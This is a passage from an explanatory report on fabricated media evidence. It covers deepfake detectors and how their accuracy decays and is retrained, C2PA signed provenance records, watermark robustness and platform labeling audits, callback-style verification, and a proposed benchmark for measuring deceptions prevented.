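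State courts may see more fakes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she knows of no central place for courts to report faked evidence and believes it is much more common than the public record shows. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana gave the example of a spouse who clones a partner's voice to fake a threatening message, then asks for a restraining order. Judges often grant emergency orders before the other side can dispute the evidence.

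Canada has no reported civil rulings on the attempted use of deepfakes, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026). In it, the lawyer Emily Hazlett warns against taking "false comfort" from this, because a successful deepfake is one that nobody detects.

The known cases show that fabricated recordings reach courts, that one led to an indictment, and that litigants call recordings fake without evidence. They don't show how often exhibits are fabricated, and a court would need that base rate to turn a detector's likelihood ratio into a probability. To estimate it, researchers would have to trace a random sample of exhibits, including unchallenged ones, back to the devices that recorded them.

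## Detector upkeep, origin marks and checks outside the file

OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text on January 31, 2023, and withdrew it on July 20 because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a note added to the company's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”* reports that the detector caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9. If one essay in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the detector's flags would fall on human writers. OpenAI published both figures at launch, so the tool was too weak from the start rather than worsening with age, which is unsurprising given the theoretical limits on text detection.

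TrueMedia.org, the free checking service behind Deepfake-Eval-2024, closed for a different reason. Its founder, Oren Etzioni, cited the high cost of maintaining it in GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector*. About 15 people, including volunteers and interns, had run it with six detectors of their own and others from partner companies. *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) says that users had analyzed more than 60,000 files in under a year, and that access would end on January 13, 2025. Etzioni had planned the project for the 2024 elections, and he said the expected "tsunami of disinformation" had not arrived.

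TrueMedia published its models and code two weeks after it closed (*Open source release*, 2025). Publishing a detector preserves it, as DARPA's catalog does for SemaFor's tools, but someone still has to train it on new fakes. Georgetown University has since taken over the project, which now offers a test version on request.

### How fast accuracy falls

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute in London tried to measure how much worse a detector performs after a few months without updates. They trained the same detector design on two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of videos of people talking to webcams. The fakes in the newer version came from tools that the researchers describe as about six months more advanced.

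| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Older version | 98.7% | 2.7% | 0.997 |
| Older version | Newer version | 64.2% | 4.2% | 0.902 |
| Newer version | Newer version | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.998 |
| Newer version | Older version | 97.8% | 24.2% | 0.945 |

The older detector missed about 1% of the fakes from its own period and 36% of the newer ones. Six months of progress in generators may not explain the whole increase, because about half of the newer fakes were avatars (talking videos generated from a single photograph) and the older collection had none. The last row also suggests differences between the collections, since the newer detector wrongly flagged a quarter of the older genuine clips, which better generators can't explain.

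Image detectors seem to lose less on average, though the losses vary a lot between detectors. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors on 33 generators, 14 of which came out after December 2024. The published averages imply that the best detector's AUC was about 0.98 on the 19 older generators and 0.93 on the 14 newer ones. Another detector fell from about 0.96 to 0.86, while the weakest did equally well on both groups.

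A generator's release date may matter mainly because newer generators are often less familiar to the detector. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examines when a detector's scores stop matching the true chance that a file is fake, using 21 face generators from 2016 to 2024. The match was slightly worse for newer generators, but the link with age disappeared once the analysis accounted for how well the detector could separate each generator's fakes from genuine files. With only 21 generators, the study could have missed a modest effect of age. Still, the result suggests that a fixed retraining date is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy on fresh files.

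*Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that is retrained whenever its accuracy on newly generated images drops below 90%. A platform would do better to track the detection rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. Either rule needs a steady supply of new files of known origin.

### Detectors that keep retraining

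Miyachi and Uys, who work at the detection company BitMind, describe how it gets that supply from a paid competition. Some participants submit synthetic images and videos from the newest generators, and they earn more when their files fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors. Checkers confirm that each synthetic file matches the requested description and inspect its origin record. The set of test files changes about every four hours, and the best detector in each round takes the whole reward for its type of media. BitMind then trains the winning design further and releases a fixed version to customers.

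So the data changes within hours, but the versions in the study are two to three months apart. Miyachi and Uys ran three successive versions on the same files, which came from generators that the first version had never seen:

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The later versions had trained on other files from those generators, so the gains don't show that BitMind's detector could recognize output from generators it had not trained on. The winning designs may also have changed between versions, and the researchers did not test how much the new data alone contributed.

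The April version also caught 92% of the fake images and 80% of the fake videos that participants made more than two months later, and these rates barely changed over the three weeks tested. The test included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure the false-positive rate. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the same video model at the same threshold wrongly flagged 14% of genuine clips.

The competition also can't guarantee coverage of new types of generator. The April image model had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 generators in one collection but 0.856 on Hourglass, which computes pixels directly instead of expanding a compressed version of the picture. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces of that expansion step. If so, it could perform worse on a popular generator without the step until enough of that generator's output entered the competition.

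Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues at the Greek center CERTH, who don't sell a detector, tried a cheaper method in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026). They had a language model read 3,841 fact-checking articles and an image-reading model pick out 2,884 pictures that the articles described as AI-generated. In a manual check of 300, about 92% were correct. They added up to 305 images from each of 19 recent generators and matched the fakes with similar genuine pictures from news sites and social media.

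After retraining, average accuracy on nine test collections rose from 72.5% to 80.5% for one detector, RINE, and from 75.5% to 84.6% for another, SPAI. RINE became better at telling fake from genuine, with its AUC rising from 0.84 to 0.91. SPAI's AUC rose only from 0.90 to 0.92, so a new threshold might have produced much of its accuracy gain without any retraining.

Training only on new material can also make a detector lose abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Pantsios and colleagues left out the old data, RINE's accuracy on Chameleon, a difficult set of images that people had shared online, fell from 79.6% to 66.2%. Mixing in a 5% sample of the old data brought it back to 78.6%. They also simulated four updates at three-month intervals, and the third slightly lowered the average AUC, so an operator should test every update before installing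 it.

Fact-checks are a good source of labels, but they arrive late and cover only fakes that someone has already exposed, so a detector trained on them will be best at recognizing the kinds of fakes people were already catching.

### Signed records of origin

With origin marks, the tool that makes a file records where it came from, so nobody has to infer it later. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials.

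When a camera, editing program or generator that supports the standard saves a file, it writes a list of statements, for example that a certain program generated the image. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. According to Microsoft, these are X.509 certificates, the kind that secure websites use.

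To check the record, a program recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the signed one. It then tests the signature with the public key in the certificate and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted organizations. If the picture is edited in another participating program, that program adds its own signed entry.

Ordinary metadata greatly improved detection in MediFor's 2020 video test, but anyone can rewrite it. A forger can't rewrite a signed record without the key, but can easily remove the record. Taking a screenshot removes it, and so does uploading the file to a platform that re-encodes it without copying the record across.

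*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* explains that a valid signature shows nobody has changed the statements since they were signed. The signature can't reveal an edit that no program recorded, or establish that the scene is real. For example, someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake and get a valid record of a photograph.

The signing keys need protection too, since a forger who extracts one from a camera can sign anything. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026), a Microsoft report, discusses secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, as a way to strengthen such devices. Certificates that identify the signer raise another problem, because someone who films an abuse of power may not want the file to identify them. Microsoft has published a prototype that hides the signer's identity but still lets others check the record.

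### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Some methods add it to a finished file through changes too small to notice. Others add it during generation, for instance by starting a diffusion model from noise that contains a hidden pattern. Either way, a matching decoder later tries to read the mark.

Watermarks can reach the very low false-positive rates that detectors can't. Suppose the mark is a string of 100 bits, each 0 or 1. A decoder that reads an unmarked picture returns more or less random bits, and each one matches by chance half the time. If the decoder reports a mark only when at least 80 bits match, the chance of a false report is

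(1/2¹⁰⁰) × [C(100,80) + C(100,81) + … + C(100,100)] ≈ 0.0000000006

where C(100,80) is the number of ways to choose which 80 of the 100 bits match. A platform with a million unmarked uploads a day would get about one false report every five years, and a genuine mark would survive errors in 20 of its bits. Real decoders don't return perfectly random bits, so the developer still has to test the rate on real pictures.

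Durability is the harder problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* collects detection rates for several watermarks after AI tools had altered the marked images, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%:

| Watermark | Image redrawn by an AI model | Edit to the whole image | Edit to one area | Image turned into video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN (2019) | 11% | 15% | 46% | 3% |
| StegaStamp (2020) | 92% | 79% | 99% | 31% |
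| TrustMark (2023) | 22% | 69% | 68% | 40% |
| VINE-R (2025) | 99.8% | 93% | 97% | 36% |

The VINE-R mark almost always survives redrawing, but the decoder misses it about two times in three after an AI model animates the picture. A forger could therefore often get a video with no detectable mark by animating a marked image with a generator that adds no mark of its own.

Ordinary processing does less damage. Another watermark, WAM, remained detectable 96% to 98% of the time after common changes, and 56% to 63% of the time after an AI model had redrawn the picture with the same content. For one class of image generators, a recent audit cited in the same review found that a single marked picture can be enough for an attacker to remove or copy the mark without the secret key. Copying is worse for anyone who relies on real footage, because a forger could put an AI company's mark on a genuine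 photograph to get it dismissed as synthetic.

The review recommends using watermarks and signed records together. A signed record can describe an edit in detail but is easily separated from the file. If that happens, a checker can use the watermark, which carries little information itself, to find a stored copy of the record.

### What happens to marks after a file leaves its maker

EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, describes the main origin-marking systems. Google embeds its SynthID watermark in images, audio and video from its own tools, and OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance combines invisible marks with C2PA records. Each company's public checker covers only its own output, so a person with a suspicious picture has to try each one.

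The checkers have also missed images after ordinary changes. Google's SynthID checker missed a Google-generated image that had been photographed off a screen. In a Reuters analysis from July 2026, Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. OpenAI's checker also can't recognize images that the company's older models made before the watermark existed.

Two audits measured what viewers of social media actually see. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labeled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

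| Platform | Share of AI content labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These results are close to a best case, because the files were fresh, came from large companies that had promised to mark them, and reached the platforms without any attempt at disguise. The audits counted only visible labels, so they don't show whether a platform destroyed a mark or kept it without displaying a label.

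Generators are responsible for part of the failure. Meta's assistant didn't seem to attach Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It instead used a simpler metadata tag from IPTC, a press standards body. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that Instagram recognized this tag in some images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled all the OpenAI content, so labeling can work when the generator and the platform use the same system.

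Laws in California and the European Union have required public checkers since August 2, 2026. The California law applied immediately to generators with at least a million users. In Europe, 82 companies signed a code of practice that commits them to offering a checker, and every provider had until December 2 to make its output detectable in some way. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a joint test with WITNESS, covered 13 large providers. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public checker. Of the other six, only one provider's checker recognized every image from its own generator.

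Even with full compliance, anyone who runs a generator on their own computer could leave out the part that adds the watermark.

That is why a missing mark doesn't prove that a file is genuine. Suppose a third of AI files keep a readable mark and genuine files never have one. A missing mark then multiplies the odds of a fake by two-thirds, so an exhibit that was 50% likely to be fake is still 40% likely. This assumes the forger picked a generator without thinking about marks. If the forger chose one that adds none, the missing mark is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50%. A missing camera signature is equally weak evidence of forgery, since many cameras don't sign their files and a genuine file loses its origin record as easily as a fake one.

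### Checks that don't read the file

In 2024 someone impersonating a Ferrari executive tried to deceive a colleague. The attempt ended when the colleague asked a question that only the real executive could have answered.

A 2026 case in Japan ended similarly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* describes an applicant to a Tokyo IT company who appeared in a video interview under the identity of a real executive, apparently with an AI-generated face. The applicant asked to work entirely from home and withdrew on hearing that the job required coming in. A later check matched the résumé to the real executive. Outside analysts also found odd hairlines, misaligned eyes and lips that didn't match the sound, but only in a recording, after the applicant had withdrawn.

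In both cases the test would have worked equally well against a flawless fake. Improving the generator doesn't give the forger knowledge of what two colleagues discussed last week, or a way to appear at the office as someone else. Re-encoding, which ruins many pixel tests, makes no difference either. Calling back works for the same reason. An employee who gets an urgent request by video hangs up and dials the number in the company directory, so the forger has to control that phone line as well as fake the face and voice.

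These checks have weaknesses that don't appear in two success stories. Reporters hear more often about impostors who gave up than about those who had read the victim's emails and knew the answer. Staff may skip a callback when the supposed boss is impatient, and requiring applicants to attend in person shuts out some honest people who live far away.

For a video of a public event, there is often nobody to question, so investigators trace the source instead. They look for the earliest copy, contact whoever posted it, and ask for the original file and other footage from the same phone. They can also compare the clip with recordings by other people who were there. This takes hours at best, and it fails when the first uploader can't be found.

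### Counting prevented deceptions

Standard benchmarks score only whether a program labeled a clip correctly, so they don't count the Ferrari colleague's question. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* proposes scoring the whole interaction. Each test scenario specifies the channel, the people's roles, the action the attacker wants, the moment when the victim could complete it, and how the interaction ends. The proposal has three main measures besides the precision at different base rates described earlier.

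The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks in which the victim doesn't carry out the harmful action. Detecting the fake doesn't count if the victim still acts on it. Some attacks fail without any defense, so the researchers also subtract the rate in a comparison group that lacks it. If staff refuse 70 of 100 staged attacks unaided and 90 of 100 with a warning system, the prevention rate with the system is 90%, and the system accounts for 20 percentage points of that.

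The benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary interference. Measuring it prevents a defense from scoring well by challenging everybody. The legitimate scenarios should resemble the attacks, because real executives also make urgent requests for money.

The decision margin measures timing as the time of the victim's decision minus the time of the intervention. If an employee sends the money six minutes into a call, a warning at four minutes has a margin of two minutes and could prevent the loss. A warning at seven minutes has a margin of minus one minute and counts as a failure, even if the detector was right about the voice.

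A defense may also use signs from the conversation, such as a claim of authority that nobody can confirm, a request to skip normal procedure, or pressure that grows when the victim wants to check. In the paper's invented example, a caller posing as a chief executive wants a secret transfer by day's end and says there is no time to consult the finance chief. The researchers would compare four setups: no defense, a media detector alone, conversation signs alone, and both together.

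The benchmark is still only a proposal, and the researchers don't know whether different people would label the conversation signs the same way. Norms of politeness and urgency vary between cultures, so signs that work in one country could raise false alarms in another. Analyzing conversations also means recording them, which a callback doesn't require. In staged attacks, participants who expect an attack behave differently from people on an ordinary working day.

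### What each approach needs

| Approach | What keeps it working | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | New fakes and genuine files of known origin, and money for retraining | Unfamiliar generators, repeated re-encoding, deliberate evasion |
| Signed record | Cameras, generators and platforms that all support the standard | A screenshot, or a tool that doesn't sign |
| Watermark | Generator companies that embed a mark and maintain a checker | An unmarked generator, heavy alteration |
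| Callback, question or meeting | Staff time and a trusted way to reach the real person | Staff who skip the check, or nobody to contact |

Fresh data is the need a single organization can most easily meet by itself. CERTH's update used a few thousand new fakes, and most of the work was automatic. Video of people takes more effort. Richings and colleagues found that adapting last year's detector worked better with fakes of only a few dozen people, but starting from a general image model worked better once they had about 100. Either way, the expense returns with each generation of tools, and TrueMedia.org closed partly because of it.

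Marking a file takes few resources, but no company can make marks work on its own. A company that signs every image gains little if platforms discard the signatures, and a forger needs only one good generator that doesn't add marks. Marks are most useful for the large volume of AI media that people make without meaning to deceive, which platforms can label and exclude from closer review.

Staff checks can be affordable when there are few of them. At a base rate of 0.1%, the defense in the proposal's example intervenes 1,089 times and stops 90 attacks. If each intervention were a five-minute callback, staff would spend about 91 hours in total, or about one hour per attack stopped. A bank could justify that for large transfers. A platform that receives a million clips a day can't make calls about most of them, so it has to rely on surviving origin marks and up-to-date detectors.
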